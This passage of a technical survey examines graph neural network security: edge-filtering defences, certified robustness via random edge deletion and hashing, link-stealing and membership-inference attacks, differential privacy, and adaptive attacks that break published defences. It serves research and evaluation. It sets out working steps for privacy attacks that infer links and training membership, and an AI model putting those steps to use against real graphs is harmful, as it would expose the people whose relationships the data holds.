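2. A randomly chosen node elsewhere in the graph predicts, from the suspicious node's features, how many neighbours that node should have.
3. If the prediction differs from the actual number, the same outside node estimates how likely each of the suspicious node's links is.
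4. The network flags the links that score below a threshold.

On Cora, with Metattack adding edges at a 20% rate, low attention alone flagged 85.5% of the false edges and 5.6% of the genuine ones. The extra steps lowered these shares to 83.0% and 0.9%. The full procedure caught 901 false edges, missed about 184 and wrongly flagged 47 genuine ones. On Citeseer, it caught 79.6% of the false edges and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the genuine ones.

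With a 20% budget, the network reached 77.0% on Cora (against 72.5% for the best competing defence), 70.5% on Citeseer (against 66.2%), 80.9% on PolBlogs (against 75.4%) and 83.0% on PubMed (against 82.8%). Liu and colleagues report neither clean accuracy nor an MLP baseline, so these results do not show how much accuracy the design loses on clean graphs or whether the edges still helped.

The evaluation also included "secondary" attacks, in which G-EPA used each competing defence as its surrogate. Graph Agent Network has no global model to copy, so it was tested on the graphs produced by the attacks on its competitors. It scored between 69.2% and 78.4%, higher than every competitor, but it was the only method that did not face an attack designed for it.

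On Citeseer, PolBlogs and PubMed, 14 of the competitors' 15 accuracies under the secondary attack are exactly 8.50 points below those under Metattack. The reported spreads range from 0.7 to 2.7 points, so separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a constant gap. Anyone relying on the comparison should repeat it first.

The one-hop view limits what a node receives in one round, but by design, information can travel further over many rounds. The view does not protect against a false edge attached directly to the target, which is where many attackers would put one. Against such an edge, the defence depends on the learned attention weights and the filter.

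The theory behind the filter has a gap too. Liu and colleagues state that, for any graph, a single set of linear weights on the features of two nodes can tell whether they are linked. Such a score is the sum of a number for each node, so the scores must satisfy

$$s(1,2) + s(3,4) = s(1,4) + s(3,2).$$

If nodes 1 and 2 are linked and nodes 3 and 4 are linked, but the other two pairs are not, no threshold can place both linked pairs above it and both unlinked pairs below. The filter can still work in practice because each node has its own trained weights.

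### Deleting edges at random and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a robustness certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. The simplest version for graphs makes many copies of the graph, deletes each edge in each copy independently with probability $d$, and classifies the node in every copy. It predicts the most common class.

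Suppose the top class has a vote share of $p$ on the clean graph, and an attacker then inserts $r$ edges. In a share $d^r$ of the new copies, the random deletion removes all $r$ of them. What remains in those copies has exactly the same distribution as a copy of the clean graph, so the top class still wins a share $p$ of their votes. In the worst case it wins none of the others. Its new share $p'$ therefore satisfies

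$$p' \ge p\, d^{\,r}.$$

If $p\,d^r$ is above one half, no other class can overtake the predicted one, so the prediction is certified against any $r$ insertions. With $p = 0.95$ and $d = 0.9$, the predicted class keeps a share of at least $0.95 \times 0.9^6 = 0.505$ after six insertions, but the bound falls to 0.454 after seven, so the method certifies up to six. With $d = 0.5$, the bound is 0.475 after one insertion, so the method cannot certify the prediction against any.

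The proof holds for any classifier and whichever edges the attacker picks, but the classifier must stay fixed. It therefore covers edges inserted after training but not poisoning.

Deletions are easier to certify with the same noise. If an attacker removes $r$ edges, the new copies have the same distribution as the clean copies in which chance had already deleted those edges, and these make up a share $d^r$ of all clean copies. Even if every vote against the top class came from them, the top class would keep

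$$p' \ge 1 - \frac{1-p}{d^{\,r}}.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $d = 0.9$, this certifies robustness to 21 edge deletions but only six insertions, and the attacks used to test defenses mostly add edges.

The share $p$ must be estimated from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, typically 99.9%. If 9,500 of 10,000 copies yield the top class, the true share is at least about 94.3% at that confidence, and the certificate still covers six insertions. With 950 of 1,000 copies, the lower limit on the share drops to about 92%, and the certificate covers only five insertions.

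### What strong deletion leaves of the graph

Raising $d$ makes a copy more likely to contain none of the attacker's edges, so the certificate grows. Raising $d$ also deletes more genuine edges. The table shows the effect on a node with four genuine neighbours, assuming $p = 0.95$.

| Deletion probability $d$ | Certified insertions | Neighbours left on average | Copies with no neighbours left |
|---|---|---|---|
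| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 12 | 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 63 | 0.04 | 96% |

At $d = 0.9$, the node has no neighbours left in two-thirds of the copies. An ordinary GNN can use only the node's own features in these copies, so it makes the same prediction for all of them. Because they form a majority, this is also the smoothed prediction. In the two-class example with four neighbours, accuracy would fall from 81.8% to 69.1%, the same as without edges.

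Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, the bound can certify $r$ insertions only if $d^r > 1/2$. With the same $d$, any node with $r$ or fewer genuine neighbours loses all of them in more than half the copies, so its features alone decide its class. On a graph like Cora, where papers have four neighbours on average, a certificate against six insertions leaves most nodes with a prediction based only on their features.

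Well-connected nodes can benefit from both. At $d = 0.9$, a node with 50 neighbours keeps five on average and loses all 50 in only 0.5% of copies.

A feature-only classifier is at the end of this scale, where $d = 1$. Changing edges after training cannot affect its predictions, so they are certified for any budget. A large certificate is therefore easy to obtain and means little without high accuracy. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of nodes that a classifier labels correctly and can also certify at a given budget.

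### AuditVotes: repairing the copies before they vote

Lai and colleagues try to recover the lost accuracy by repairing each random copy before the GNN classifies it. They start from SparseSmooth, a 2020 method that deletes each edge with probability $p_-$ and adds an edge between each unlinked pair with probability $p_+$.

Random additions allow larger certificates against insertions, because an edge the attacker inserts could also have appeared by chance. With $p_- = 0.6$ and no additions, the simple bound certifies at most one insertion. With $p_+ = 0.2$, the largest possible certificate on Cora-ML is 48. The simple bound $p\,d^r$ does not apply when edges are added, so the calculation instead compares how likely each random copy is with and without the attacker's edges.

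On Citeseer, $p_+ = 0.2$ gives each node about 420 random neighbours, while only one or two of its genuine neighbours remain. The GNN is then no more accurate than guessing.

AuditVotes removes links between nodes with dissimilar features from each copy, and adds links between similar ones. Its most accurate version, SimAug, learns the similarity from the training graph:

$$S_{uv} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} \cos\left(w_q \circ x_u,\; w_q \circ x_v\right).$$

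Each vector $w_q$ weights the features, $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the final score averages $m$ such comparisons. The certificate remains valid because the repair step is treated as part of the classifier and uses only the random copy and the features.

The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy against 20 edge changes. For deletions, the noise only deletes edges, with $p_- = 0.8$. For insertions, it uses $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.2$.

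| Graph | Attack | SparseSmooth, clean | SparseSmooth, certified | With SimAug, clean | With SimAug, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 20 deletions | 70.0 | 51.7 | 73.8 | 60.8 |
| Cora-ML | 20 deletions | 78.1 | 48.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 |
| PubMed | 20 deletions | 78.8 | 58.7 | 80.0 | 66.2 |
| Citeseer | 20 insertions | 14.7 | 14.7 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Cora-ML | 20 insertions | 14.0 | 14.0 | 75.0 | 71.2 |
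| PubMed | 20 insertions | Out of memory | Out of memory | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Against deletions, SimAug raises certified accuracy by 7.5 to 12.6 points and clean accuracy by one to four. Against insertions, the gains look very large because the baseline classifier no longer works in that setting. The paper's abstract reports a 409% improvement in certified accuracy on Cora-ML.

SimAug's accuracy on Citeseer and PubMed is the same with 20 insertions as with none, probably because the repaired copies depend mostly on the features. On Citeseer, 80% of edges join nodes of the same class in the original graph, 19% in the noisy copies and 90% in the repaired copies. Since this share is higher after the repair than in the original, the repaired graph is closer to one that SLAPS would build from features than to a restored copy of the observed graph.

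An MLP trained on the same labels would therefore be the most informative baseline, but the tables do not include one. If it reached 71% on Citeseer, it would match SimAug's certified accuracy there and keep that accuracy at every budget. It would also avoid classifying 10,000 copies, which took about nine minutes on Cora-ML. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the repair helps less when features are missing or uninformative, and an MLP also does badly in those cases.

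AuditVotes also discards votes in which the GNN's confidence is low. Adding this filter to SimAug raises certified accuracy against 20 deletions from 61.4% to 66.7% on Cora-ML and from 60.8% to 65.9% on Citeseer. AuditVotes claims that the certificate remains valid with any such filter, but the proof assumes that filtering leaves the mix of random copies unchanged, which is not true in general.

A counterexample needs only one inserted edge and $d = 0.9$. Suppose 1% of the clean copies pass the filter and all of them vote for class A. A's share of the votes is then 100%, so the theorem certifies the prediction against one insertion. After the attack, 90% of the copies lack the new edge, and 1% of those pass and vote for A, which is 0.9% of all copies. If the 10% that contain the edge all pass and vote for B, then B wins by 10% of all copies to 0.9%. The error should be small when the filter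 discards few votes, but the figures without the filter are safer to rely on.

### Splitting the edges into fixed groups

GNNCert (2024) divides the edges into $T_s$ groups using a hash function instead of random sampling. The hash function is a fixed rule that turns the names of an edge's two nodes into a group number. A GNN then classifies the node once with each group, and each result counts as one vote. Inserting or deleting an edge affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. Ignoring ties, the prediction is safe against $r$ edge changes if the top class leads by more than $2r$ votes. For example, with 20 groups and a lead of 15 votes, seven changes cannot overturn the prediction.

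On Cora-ML with 20 groups, GNNCert reached 68.3% clean accuracy and 65.1% certified accuracy against seven changes. Repairing each group with SimAug raised these figures to 77.0% and 74.2%. Classification took a fraction of a second. The certificate is exact because it does not rely on estimated vote shares. With 20 groups, however, it cannot cover more than about ten changes.

Splitting the edges has the same side effect as deleting most of them. A node with fewer than ten neighbours has no edges in more than half of the 20 groups, so without the repair step its features alone determine the vote. The average node in Cora-ML has 5.7 neighbours.

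A later version, AGNNCert, works on a product graph with 2.4 million nodes and about 50 neighbours per node. With 100 groups, it had 84.2% clean accuracy and 83.0% certified accuracy against 30 changes. A repair step based on cosine similarity raised both accuracies by only 0.6 percentage points.

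## Checking whether node identity and links are hidden

The name "anonymous graph convolutional network" suggests privacy, but a classifier that ignores edges can still reveal a lot about the people in its graph. A lender that bought an "anonymous" classifier to predict credit might expect any of four things:

- The classifier reads no edges when it makes a prediction.
- Someone who observes a query cannot tell which customer it concerns.
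- Someone who sees the outputs or the weights cannot infer whether two customers are linked.
- Someone who sees the outputs or the weights cannot tell whether a customer was in the training data.

Reading no edges stops structure attacks at prediction time. The other three properties concern privacy, and none of them follows from it.

### What AN-GCN hides

| Property | Does AN-GCN have it? | Reason |
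|---|---|---|
| Reads no edges at prediction | Yes | It needs only node numbers and features |
| Hides which node a query concerns | No | Each node has its own noise interval |
| Hides links | Not shown | Training uses the true eigenvectors |
| Hides who was in the training graph | No | It can classify only nodes from that graph |

Liu and colleagues argue that AN-GCN hides node positions and the relationships between users from attackers, but they report no privacy test. The answers in the table come from analysing the published design, not from attacking a trained model.

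An observer who sees the random number $z$ that enters the generator can work out the node. The intervals have half-width $r$ and lie side by side, so the node's number is the whole number nearest to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z}{r} + N + 1\right).$$

On Cora, with $N = 2{,}708$ and $r = 2.72$, the input $z = 100$ gives 1,372.9, so the query concerns node 1,373. The intervals barely overlap, so this method identifies the right node about 99.3% of the time. More overlap would hide the node better, but then the generator could not determine which row to produce. A node number is at most a pseudonym, and anyone with the list matching numbers to customers can look up the name.

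Links could leak through the matrix $U^D$, which starts as a copy of the true eigenvectors. For two different nodes $i$ and $j$, the Laplacian gives

$$A_{ij} = -\sum_{l=1}^{N} \lambda_l\, u_l(i)\, u_l(j),$$

so someone who has the eigenvectors needs only the eigenvalues to recover every edge. In the three-node graph 1–2–3, the constant eigenvector has eigenvalue 0. If the attacker knows that nodes 1 and 3 are not linked, the formula gives $0 = \lambda_2/2 - \lambda_3/6$, so $\lambda_3 = 3\lambda_2$. It also gives $A_{12} = A_{23} = \lambda_3/3$. Both entries must be 1 if the graph has any edges, and the attacker has recovered the whole graph from one missing link.

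Cora has 2,708 eigenvalues, so the attacker would need to know whether roughly that many pairs of nodes are linked. Because 99.85% of pairs are unlinked, the attacker could guess that 2,708 random pairs have no edge. Only about four of those guesses would be wrong, though the calculation would have to tolerate the errors.

The danger depends on how much of the original matrix remains. A literal reading of the algorithm implies that 58% of Cora's nodes kept their exact rows. If so, an attacker with the weights could try to recover the edges among those nodes, which would cover about a third of all node pairs. If training replaced every row many times, this attack would fail. An attacker could still change one node's features and see which other nodes' predictions change. This would show how nodes influence each other in the model, but it is unclear how closely that influence follows the true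 edges.

### Link stealing

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that links can be inferred from a GNN's outputs. The attack works because averaging tends to make linked nodes look alike. This tendency also makes an ordinary GCN a poor purifier.

The simplest attack needs only each node's predicted class probabilities, and guesses that two nodes are linked if their probabilities are highly correlated. To measure its success, He et al. used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair ranks above a randomly chosen unlinked one (0.5 for random guessing, 1 for a perfect attack). Against a two-layer GCN, the attack reached 0.959 on Citeseer but only 0.635 on ENZYMES, a chemical graph. An attacker who already knew half of the links could train a classifier to find the rest, which raised the AUC to 0.973 on Citeseer and 0.882 on ENZYMES.

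These figures overstate how much the GNN itself reveals about links, because linked papers also have similar features. On Citeseer, comparing features alone gave an AUC of 0.878, so an attacker who already has the features gains less from the GNN than the AUC of 0.959 suggests.

He and colleagues attacked only GNNs and used an MLP as a reference model to help the attacker. In *Graph in the Vault*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) also attacked a network trained on features alone. They reached an AUC of 0.754 on Cora and 0.790 on Citeseer, compared with 0.972 and 0.987 for an ordinary GNN. The features-only network never saw any edges, so it cannot have leaked them. Its AUC is above 0.5 only because similar papers tend to cite one another. A privacy test of an edge-free design should therefore compare its AUC with that of a features-only network, not with 0.5.

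Neither paper tested attacks on a distilled student such as GLNN. Such a student gives the same outputs for two new nodes whether or not they are linked, since it receives only their features. Links between training nodes are more exposed because they influenced the soft labels the student learned from. GLNN's predictions for linked nodes agree almost as closely as its teacher's do. Link-stealing attacks use this agreement to infer edges, so GLNN may leak nearly as much about its training edges as the GNN it replaces.

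Newer attacks also look for links between nodes with different outputs, which a similarity test misses. *LinkThief* (Zhang, 2024) adds knowledge of graph structure from a partly leaked target graph and a second graph that the attacker owns. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studies models that classify new nodes and finds that their outputs reveal links even to an attacker who knows nothing about the graph's structure. A low AUC for the 2020 attack is therefore weak evidence that links are hidden.

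### Rebuilding the whole graph

In edge reconstruction, an attacker tries to recover the full list of edges, which is much harder than ranking a linked pair above an unlinked one. He et al. also turned their similarity scores into yes-or-no guesses. On a Citeseer test set with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, the attack found 99.1% of the links, and 78.8% of the pairs it flagged were linked.

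Those rates imply the attack flagged about 27% of the unlinked pairs. Citeseer has 4,732 edges and about 5.5 million unlinked pairs, so the same rule applied to the whole graph would find about 4,700 links and wrongly flag about 1.5 million pairs. Only about one in 315 flagged pairs would be a real link. A stricter threshold would improve this ratio but miss more links. The attack is therefore more dangerous to two people whom the attacker already suspects of being connected than to the graph as a whole.

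Other attacks reconstruct the whole graph at once. An attacker with the model's weights can adjust a candidate adjacency matrix until the model's predictions on it match the known labels, much as G-EPA adjusts edges to produce wrong labels. *DM4Steal* (2024) uses a diffusion model, like the one in DiffSP, to generate a likely graph from what the attacker knows, which may be the features, part of the graph or a similar dataset.

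### Membership inference

Being in a dataset can itself be sensitive, for example if the graph contains only patients with a certain disease. A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a node was in the training data. He, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, relied on the fact that models tend to be more confident about nodes they trained on. Their attack has four steps:

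1. Obtain a similar graph and split its nodes into two groups.
2. Train a "shadow" GNN on one group.
3. Query the shadow GNN about both groups, and train a small network to tell them apart from the two highest class probabilities for each node.
4. Apply that network to the target model's outputs.

The membership inference attack reached 79.1% accuracy against GraphSAGE on Citeseer when the query contained only the node's own features. It did worse when the attacker also supplied the edges and features of nodes within two steps, because those nodes included both members and non-members of the training set. Withholding edges at prediction time therefore doesn't prevent membership inference.

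An MLP trained without edges can also reveal which nodes' features and labels it learned from, though it reveals nothing about the edges beyond what the features show. In *GAP*, Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar attack on an MLP and reached an AUC of 0.82 on a Facebook friendship graph, 0.71 on a graph of Reddit posts and 0.73 on a graph of Amazon products. GraphSAGE leaked less, with AUCs of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.59 on the same graphs.

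Researchers disagree about the cause of the leak. In *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021) attribute it mainly to the additional structural information that a GNN uses. Sajadmanesh and colleagues instead attribute it to the difference between training and test accuracy, which was smaller for GraphSAGE than for the other models. The MLP results show that a large leak is possible without any structural information, though structure may still add to it.

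A membership claim also has to specify which data it covers. For their attack, He and colleagues define members as nodes in the training graph. This makes the question trivial, in their view, for transductive models such as AN-GCN, because every node that such a model can classify is a member. Sajadmanesh and colleagues instead ask whether a node's label was used in training, which is meaningful even for a transductive model. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines a node's input to include its neighbourhood, so the answer may also depend on which neighbours the model receives.

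### Differential privacy

Attacks can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack cannot show that it is private. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds for every attack. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two adjacent graphs $G$ and $G'$ and any set of outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(G) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(G') \in S] + \delta.$$

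Two graphs are adjacent under edge-level privacy if they differ by one edge, and under node-level privacy if they differ by one node together with its features, label and edges. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the output is almost equally likely with or without the edge or node. $\delta$ allows for a small chance that this bound fails, and Sajadmanesh and colleagues keep it below one divided by the number of edges or nodes being protected.

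If we ignore $\delta$, the output can multiply an attacker's odds on a link by at most $e^\varepsilon$. The table starts with an attacker who thinks a link has a 1% chance of existing.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in the odds | Highest probability after seeing the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 times | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% |

An MLP trained on features and labels has edge-level $\varepsilon = 0$, because its output does not depend on the edges. It has no node-level guarantee, which is consistent with the successful membership attacks. Graph-MLP, GLNN and AN-GCN use the edges during training and have no proven bound. AN-GCN uses Gaussian noise, but only to select a node, and it does not scale the noise to the effect of an edge.

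### GAP: noise in the sum over neighbours

GAP obtains an edge-level guarantee by adding noise at the point where the edges enter. It works as follows:

1. Train an MLP on features and labels, and use it to turn each node's features into a short vector.
2. Scale every vector to length 1.
3. For each node, add up its neighbours' vectors and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate.
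4. Scale the results to length 1 again, and repeat the summing and scaling for up to $K$ steps across the graph.
5. Train a classifier on the stored vectors without using the edges again.

Since every vector has length 1, adding or removing one edge moves one node's sum by a distance of at most 1. This limit determines how much noise the method needs. Sajadmanesh and colleagues prove edge-level privacy with

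$$\varepsilon = \frac{K}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2K\log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

With $K = 2$, $\delta = 10^{-7}$ and $\varepsilon = 4$, the formula requires $\sigma = 2.12$. The vectors in the experiments have 16 coordinates, so the noise has a typical length of about $2.12 \times \sqrt{16} = 8.5$. The sum for a Cora paper with four neighbours has a length of at most 4, so the noise would typically be more than twice as long. The sum for a Facebook user with 62 friends could have a length of up to 62. GAP therefore suits graphs with many edges per node, and the three test graphs are all much denser than the citation graphs.

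For node-level privacy, GAP also limits how many neighbours each node has and adds noise while training both neural networks. The table gives test accuracy with 75% of nodes used for training.

| Method | Guarantee | Facebook | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | None | 83.2 | 99.1 | 92.7 |
| GAP without noise | None | 80.0 | 99.4 | 91.2 |
| GAP | Edge-level, $\varepsilon = 4$ | 76.3 | 98.7 | 83.8 |
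| GraphSAGE on a randomly altered graph | Edge-level, $\varepsilon = 4$ | 50.4 | 84.6 | 68.3 |
| MLP | Edge-level, $\varepsilon = 0$ | 50.8 | 82.4 | 71.1 |
| GAP | Node-level, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 63.2 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| MLP trained with noise | Node-level, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 50.2 | 81.5 | 73.6 |

With edge-level privacy, GAP is more accurate than the MLP by 25.5 points on Facebook, 16.3 on Reddit and 12.7 on Amazon, so dropping the edges would reduce accuracy far more than adding noise to them. Altering the graph at random before training works much worse, and on Facebook and Amazon it makes GraphSAGE slightly less accurate than an MLP. GAP dates from 2022, so later methods may do better.

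An $\varepsilon$ of 4 or 8 gives a weak formal guarantee, as the table of odds shows, but the measured leak can be much smaller than the guarantee allows. Even at a node-level $\varepsilon$ of 16, the membership attack on GAP reached an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.53, though a stronger attack could do better.

GAP treats edges as directed, so a friendship stored in both directions counts as two edges. By the formula above, hiding the whole friendship would raise $\varepsilon$ from 4 to between 5.7 and 8. Retraining also increases the total $\varepsilon$. A shop that retrains weekly on overlapping data at $\varepsilon = 4$ could reach a total of 40 after ten weeks by the simplest bound, although more careful accounting gives a lower figure.

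### GNNVault: keeping the edges in protected hardware

Another way to protect the edges is to control who can read them. GNNVault, by Ding and colleagues, runs a GNN on a user's device but keeps the true edges in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the device's operating system cannot read. The protected memory is small, so GNNVault splits the model in two. A large public part uses a substitute graph that links each node to the two nodes whose features are most similar to its own. A small private part runs inside the protected memory, where it uses the true edges to correct the public part's results and releases only the predicted class.

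| Graph | Unprotected GNN | Public part alone | GNNVault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4 | 60.2 | 78.8 |
| Citeseer | 65.2 | 60.3 | 70.1 |
| PubMed | 77.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Amazon Computers | 75.5 | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| Amazon Photo | 83.7 | 68.3 | 84.9 |

GNNVault loses less than two points of accuracy on any of these graphs. Its five-point lead on Citeseer is probably due to a weak baseline, since GCNs usually score around 70% there. The private part needed at most 41.6 of the 96 megabytes of memory available. In the fastest version, a prediction took 52% to 131% longer than with an unprotected GNN.

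In the link-stealing test, GNNVault's AUC was 0.765 on Cora and 0.807 on Citeseer, close to the features-only network's 0.754 and 0.790. This was almost certain in advance, because the attack used the data that the public part sends to the private part, and the public part never sees the true edges. The test did not cover the released labels, which depend on the true edges. Ding and colleagues also assume that the attacker observes without tampering, and they exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

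For the lender, GNNVault addresses much the same problem as AN-GCN, while keeping the edges' contribution to accuracy. Protected hardware prevents the stored edges from being read or changed, so someone who broke into the device could not rewrite the links. A fraudster could still create links through ordinary purchases, because those would enter the protected graph as genuine data.

### Do robustness and privacy help each other?

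Sajadmanesh and colleagues cite evidence that edges with more influence on a model's outputs are easier to infer. Defences that limit the influence of each edge might therefore protect privacy too. GCN-Jaccard could also help because it deletes edges between dissimilar nodes before training. The deleted edges cannot affect the outputs, and an attacker would have trouble guessing them from the nodes' features.

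But robustness only requires the predicted class to stay the same, while privacy requires the whole output to reveal little. In the Soft Median example, adding the false neighbour moves the score from +0.40 to +0.36. The class is still A, but someone who sees the exact score could detect the new edge. *DM4Steal* also reports that its link stealing works against GNNs with defences, so a robust model needs a separate privacy test.

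Differential privacy does provide some robustness. Suppose a method with edge-level privacy and $\delta = 0$ predicts a class with probability $p$ over its random noise. After an attacker changes $r$ edges, the probability of any other prediction is at most

$$e^{r\varepsilon}(1-p).$$

If this bound is below one half, the original class is still the most likely. With $p = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound certifies the prediction against 23 edge changes. If the guarantee covers both training and prediction, as GAP's does, the certificate does too, so it is broader than one from randomised smoothing with a fixed classifier. GAP's nonzero $\delta$ weakens the certificate slightly. At $\varepsilon = 4$, however, certifying the prediction against even one change would require $p$ to be above 0.991.

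## Testing whether the robustness is real

Many defences withstand Nettack or Metattack but fail once the attacker takes the defence into account. An attack gives only an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy. If a defence scores 80% under Metattack, changing a different set of edges of the same size might lower that to 60%. A certificate gives a lower limit, but most defences have none, so the evidence for their robustness depends on how hard researchers have tried to break them.

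### A test procedure

1. Decide what the attacker knows and whether the attack comes before or after training. To look for the worst case, assume that the attacker knows the defence, its weights and the data.
2. Set the budget before running any attack, for the whole graph and for each node.
3. Tune an ordinary GCN and an MLP as carefully as the defence, on the same splits.
4. Design attacks against the defence itself, run several, and keep the lowest accuracy found at each budget.
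5. Repeat with several budgets, data splits and random seeds, and report the spread.
6. For evasion, keep the test nodes out of the training graph. For poisoning, retrain the whole defence on the altered graph.

The limit for each node matters because a budget that is small for the whole graph can be very large for one node. Five percent of the edges in Cora-ML is about 400 edges, while most of its nodes have fewer than three. An attacker could replace all of a node's neighbours, and its old label might then be wrong. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) therefore limit the number of edges the attacker can change at each node to half the node's degree, rounded down. The attacker then cannot add or delete any edge at a node that has only one, and can affect its prediction only by changing edges elsewhere, such as those of its neighbour.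 This limit may make the attack too weak, so it is worth reporting results with and without it. On Citeseer with a 25% budget, an undefended GCN scored 45.3% with the limit and 38.0% without it.

The MLP's accuracy is the same at every budget, so it serves as a fixed baseline. Once a defence falls below that accuracy, the defender would do better to ignore the edges.

### Seven defences under attacks designed for them

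The main evidence for testing defences this way comes from Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven to cover the main types. These were GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, RGCN, GNNGuard, Soft Median GDC and GRAND. GRAND blanks out the features of random nodes, averages the remaining features over the graph, and trains an MLP to give consistent predictions across many copies made this way.

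The attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD treats each possible edge change as a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers to raise the model's loss, and uses them as probabilities to draw a set of changes within the budget. For poisoning, the researchers applied the same idea to the loss after training, as Metattack does. Many defences contain a step that makes such gradients useless, so the researchers had to modify each attack separately.

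| Defence | How the researchers adapted the attack |
|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | Considered only edges that the similarity filter would keep |
| GCN-SVD | Gave each possible edge a weight for how much of it the approximation would preserve |
| RGCN | Used ordinary gradients, with one constant enlarged to keep the poisoning calculation stable |
| Pro-GNN | Left out the singular-value term and attacked several copies trained with different seeds |
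| GNNGuard | Moved the similarity cut-off so that it no longer hid the gradients of filtered edges |
| GRAND | Fixed the random seed and started from changes that had worked on Pro-GNN |
| Soft Median GDC | Measured distances to all nodes, so that every possible edge had a gradient |

These shortcuts served only to find harmful edges. The final test always used the complete defence.

The attack on GCN-SVD shows how a defence's own rule can guide the attacker. If $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are the leading eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix, the weight for an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

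$$W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}, \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top.$$

In a graph of two separate hubs, each linked to four outer nodes, keeping the four leading patterns gives each hub $P_{ii} = 1$ and each outer node $P_{ii} = 0.25$. A false edge between the hubs gets a weight of 1, while one between two outer nodes gets 0.25. The attacker should therefore connect hubs, and the strongest attacks on GCN-SVD did connect nodes with very many neighbours.

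The researchers used Citeseer and a 2,485-node version of Cora, with five data splits. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. For targeted attacks, they chose 120 nodes per split, each with 1 to 25 neighbours, and allowed up to twice as many changes as the target had neighbours. They tuned the GCN and, where possible, the defences for robustness as well as clean accuracy, because many defences did poorly with their published settings.

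To summarise a global attack in one number, they measured the area between the defence's accuracy and the MLP's:

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db,$$

where $c(b)$ is the lowest accuracy found at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two meet. Suppose the MLP scores 60%, and a defence falls steadily from 84% to 60% as the budget grows to 8% of the edges. The area is $\tfrac12 \times 24 \times 8 = 96$. A GCN that falls from 82% to 60% at a budget of 6% has an area of 66. If careless tuning left the MLP at 50%, the defence's area would grow to 193, which is why the MLP needs tuning too. The researchers rescaled the area so that 0 means no better than the MLP and 1 means perfect accuracy.

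The adaptive attacks lowered this score, and a similar one for targeted attacks, by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the Soft Median defence kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their papers had reported.

GCN-SVD did worst. On Cora, changing at most 5% of the edges cut its accuracy to 24% in one of the two global tests and 9% in the other, while random guessing among seven equally common classes would score 14%. Its RAUC was below 0.02 in one of these tests, so it lost its advantage over the MLP almost immediately. Mujkanovic and colleagues show the MLP's accuracy only in plots, so it is hard to tell exactly how many edge changes each of the other defences could withstand before becoming less accurate than the MLP.

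The attacks also show why some filters fail. The edges used to defeat GCN-Jaccard joined nodes of different classes about as often as those used to defeat the plain GCN. Enough pairs of papers from different classes share a word that the attacker can avoid the pairs that don't. Against GNNGuard, the strongest attacks linked nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than usual.

A first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour of work, and one on GCN-SVD took about three days. A quicker first test is to reuse the published altered graphs, and failing it is enough to reject a claim of worst-case robustness. The graphs designed for Pro-GNN were particularly effective against other defences. But passing the test shows little, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the attack designed for a defence did the most damage to it. GCN-SVD would have partly passed a test that used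 only graphs designed for the other models.

The comparison with the GCN probably favours the defences, because many researchers have worked on attacking GCNs, whereas most of these adaptive attacks on the defences were first attempts. The study also used small graphs and left out defences that train on attacked examples.

### A search without gradients

A later paper, *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), showed that even PRBCD, a gradient method that can be applied directly to a defence, misses much of the damage an attack can do. *EvA* uses an evolutionary attack in which each candidate is a list of edges to add or delete. The attack runs the model on many candidates, keeps those that lower accuracy most, combines parts of them, makes random changes, and repeats. It needs only the model's predictions and the true labels, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding its gradients.

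The choice of goal made a large difference. On Cora-ML with a 5% budget, a basic version of the search that used an indirect measure of error lowered accuracy only to 78.9%, while using accuracy itself as the goal lowered it to 54.0%. Cross-entropy, a common indirect measure, can waste the budget by making the model more confident about nodes it already misclassifies.

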